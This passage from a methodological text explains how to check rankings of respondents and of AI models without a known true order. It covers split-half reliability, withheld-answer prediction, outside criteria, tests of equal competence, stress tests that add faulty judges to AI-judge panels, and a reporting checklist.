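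Recent studies of AI models often check ability estimates against the same data that produced them. *Beyond Scores* (2026), for example, estimates 35 separate mathematical abilities for 41 language models and checks each estimate against the models' accuracy on the items tied to that ability. The estimate came from those same items, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed.

In *GIM* (2026), five AI judges marked the answers of 53 model configurations. Ability estimates from any single judge had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.997 with estimates from all five, and no configuration moved more than three places. This is good evidence that one judge is enough to mark these answers. The comparison doesn't measure how much the ranking would change if the same models answered different questions, because all five judges marked the same answers.

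*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) used a withheld key to test rankings by a panel of AI judges. Thirteen language models answered science questions from public benchmarks, the judges scored the answers, and the researchers compared the resulting order with the models' accuracy on those benchmarks. They tried a plain average of the scores and two kinds of weighting, neither of which needs a key. One gives more weight to questions on which the models' scores vary most, and the other to judges who agree with the rest of the panel.

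| Way of combining scores | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Weights for judges | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Weights for questions | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Both weights | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Plain average, with a random judge added | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Both weights, with a random judge added | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Thirteen models form 78 pairs, so these values of τ mean that the plain average put about nine pairs in the wrong order and the weighted version about five. The improvement is plausible, since nearly half of the questions hardly separated the models and received almost no weight, but the difference is about four pairs in a single group of models. If the accuracy figures came from the same answers that the judges marked, the check tests the marking more than the ranking.

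The random judge is an example of a test that works on any real data set. Nobody knows the true order of the real respondents or judges, but the researcher can add artificial ones whose place is known and check where the method ranks them. In another test, Apartsin and Aperstein added three broken judges to a panel of four. One gave random scores, one gave everything the same score, and one gave low scores to good answers. The correlation between the panel's average and the correct scores fell from 0.238 to 0.126, while the correlation for the weighted average was still 0.228.

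Six random judges did little harm to the weighted version either. But when five judges with the same systematic error were combined with four good ones, the five formed the consensus, received all the weight, and reversed the ranking. A researcher who tests a method by adding only random respondents will miss this failure, which also threatens HITSnDIFFs and every other method based on agreement.

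### Two halves of the same test

Without a key, the researcher can still ask whether the ranking depends on which questions happened to be on the test. Split the questions into two halves at random, rank the people on each half, and correlate the two rankings. Each half is only half as long as the test, so this understates the reliability of the full ranking. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Apartsin and Aperstein use for panels of judges, corrects for length. If k parts correlate with each other at r on average, the reliability of the whole is

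R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For a 24-question test with a discrimination of 1 and difficulties near people's abilities, the estimates from the two halves should correlate at about 0.75. With k = 2, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 1.5/1.75 = 0.86 for the full test. The square root of that, 0.93, is the expected correlation between the full-test estimates and whatever the test measures.

Two random halves of a test will agree about any stable difference between people, even if no single ability explains the answers. If a test mixes algebra and reading, for example, both halves contain the same mixture and rank people similarly. Splitting the test by subject checks for this. When Apartsin and Aperstein had six language models answer 25 new questions in each of four fields, three different models came first in at least one field, and the average Kendall correlation between two fields' rankings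 was only 0.19. Some of that disagreement is noise, because there were so few models and questions. The model that came first in explaining code, for instance, kept first place in only 60% of resamples.

Comparing the rankings from two halves of the questions can mislead in several ways. Questions about the same passage have to go into the same half, or a student who happens to understand the passage well will score higher on both. The result of a single split depends on chance, so it is better to average over many. Copying also makes the halves agree more, because a student who copies from the same neighbour throughout gets the same undeserved place in both. If the method has to find the direction of the ranking itself, a negative correlation between the halves shows that its rule for doing so is unreliable, but a positive correlation doesn't show that the direction is right, because both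 halves could be reversed.

### Predicting withheld answers

Another approach is to hide some of the answers, fit the model to the rest, and measure how well it predicts the hidden ones. This is a good way to compare models. If the 2PL predicts better than the 1PL, the differences in discrimination are probably real. Xu and colleagues supported their use of response length this way.

Predicting hidden answers is a poor way to check the order of people, since most of the success in prediction comes from knowing which questions are hard. Suppose a person's ability is 0.5 and the model estimates it as 0. On a question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the model predicts a 50% chance of success when the true chance is 62%. It would take about 250 hidden answers from that person for the loss in prediction to reach twice its standard error.

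When the answer key is unknown and each question has two options, the correct ranking and its reverse predict the answers equally well, so predictive accuracy can't show whether a ranking is reversed. A model can also predict a copier's answers very accurately without giving any information about the copier's ability.

On small data sets, testing on withheld answers may not show whether estimated weights are worth using. *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* develops a test of whether there are enough judgments to trust a weighted average over a simple one. In simulations, this test gave better guidance than cross-validation, the usual method of withholding each part of the data in turn. The same question arises in ranking, where the simple alternative is a raw score or a count of agreements with the majority.

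### A criterion from outside the test

Chance errors in the test scores don't affect grades, supervisors' ratings or a practical task, but as the example of grades and diligence showed, the worse of two decent methods can agree better with these measures.

Outside ratings used to check a ranking can also be too noisy to rank anyone reliably. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compares AI marks for 55 physics essays with the combined marks of human examiners. The Spearman correlation was about 0.1, but this doesn't show that the AI models marked badly, because the human marks themselves ranked the essays very unreliably. If two sets of human marks correlate at 0.2, a perfect ranking would correlate with one of them at only √0.2, or about 0.45. Anyone who uses outside ratings should therefore first measure how well the raters agree.

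A low correlation may also mean that the criterion measures something other than the ability being ranked. *An empirical comparison of knowledge and skill* infers people's knowledge of traditional ecology from their agreement on true-false questionnaires, one of them about arrows, and compares it with their skill. A person can know a lot about arrows and still shoot badly, so a difference between the two rankings doesn't show that the ranking by knowledge is wrong.

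When there is no criterion to check against, researchers often compare two methods with each other. In simulations, *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) compares a new model and a plain average of raters' scores with the true values used to generate the data. On real data, including assessments of people's sense of smell, the true values are unknown, so the paper reports only that the two methods' rankings correlate at 0.90. At that correlation, the methods order about one in seven pairs of people differently, and the real data don't show which method is right about those pairs.

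### Testing whether everyone is equally able

All of these checks assume that people differ in ability, but software will rank them even if they don't. Weller showed that in the cultural consensus model of Romney and colleagues, estimates of competence vary, sometimes substantially, even when everyone is equally competent.

In a small survey, chance alone can make equally competent people appear to differ. If 15 people, all with a competence of 0.6, answer 15 questions with four options each, each person gets 70% right on average, including guesses, with a standard error of 12 percentage points. This corresponds to a standard error of 0.16 in competence, so the best of the 15 will typically appear to have a competence of about 0.87 and the worst about 0.33. These figures assume a known answer key, and the spread is wider without one.

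*Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) presents a test of the null hypothesis that there is no real difference in competence, with tables of cut-offs for different kinds of data sets. If the observed differences fall short of the cut-off, luck alone could explain them, and the researcher has no grounds for ranking anyone.

A researcher whose data don't match the tables can simulate the cut-off. The *ConsensusStressTest* function in the software collection *AnthroTools* generates many surveys with competences the user sets and records the variance of the estimated competences. The example in its documentation simulates the survey described above 5,000 times and counts how often the variance exceeds 0.1. With a known key, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.025. The share of simulated surveys with a variance at least as large as the observed one estimates the probability of getting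 that much variation by chance. The same procedure works for an IRT model if every simulated respondent has the same ability and the item parameters stay at their estimated values.

Passing this test shows only that at least one person differs from the others. One careless respondent among fourteen equally competent people can be enough to pass, and so can a pair who copied from each other. Failing it doesn't prove that people are equal. If competences had a standard deviation of 0.1 in this survey, the expected variance would be 0.035 instead of 0.025, but the variance among 15 people differs by about 38% from sample to sample by chance. Detecting such small differences takes more questions.

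### Reporting the ranking

The following procedure needs no true ranking:

1. State who answered which questions, whether there was an answer key, and which model or score produced the order.
2. Test whether people differ more than luck would produce. If they don't, report the group's average and stop.
3. Fix the direction with a few questions whose answers are certain, including some that most people get wrong. Report negative correlations as negative.
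4. Simulate data of the same size from the fitted parameters and report the rank correlation with the planted order, together with the best value that the data allow. Then repeat this with a fault that the model leaves out, such as guessing, copied answers or a shared misconception.
5. Report the agreement between random halves, averaged over many splits and corrected for length, and the agreement between different subjects.
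6. Compare the ranking with a simple one, such as the raw score or agreement with the majority, and explain the largest moves. If there is a key, take the raw score from questions that the ranking method did not use.
7. Give each person a range of ranks, and give each pair of neighbours the probability that the first is really ahead. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) does this for AI agents by ranking them again in every draw from the posterior distribution. It also compares the result with the published ranking, using Spearman's correlation and a second measure that remains informative when many scores tie.
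8. Publish the answers and the code. Chen and colleagues released their six real data sets, the simulated answers and the abilities that each method estimated in every run, so other researchers can check the ranking against a substitute that its makers did not choose.
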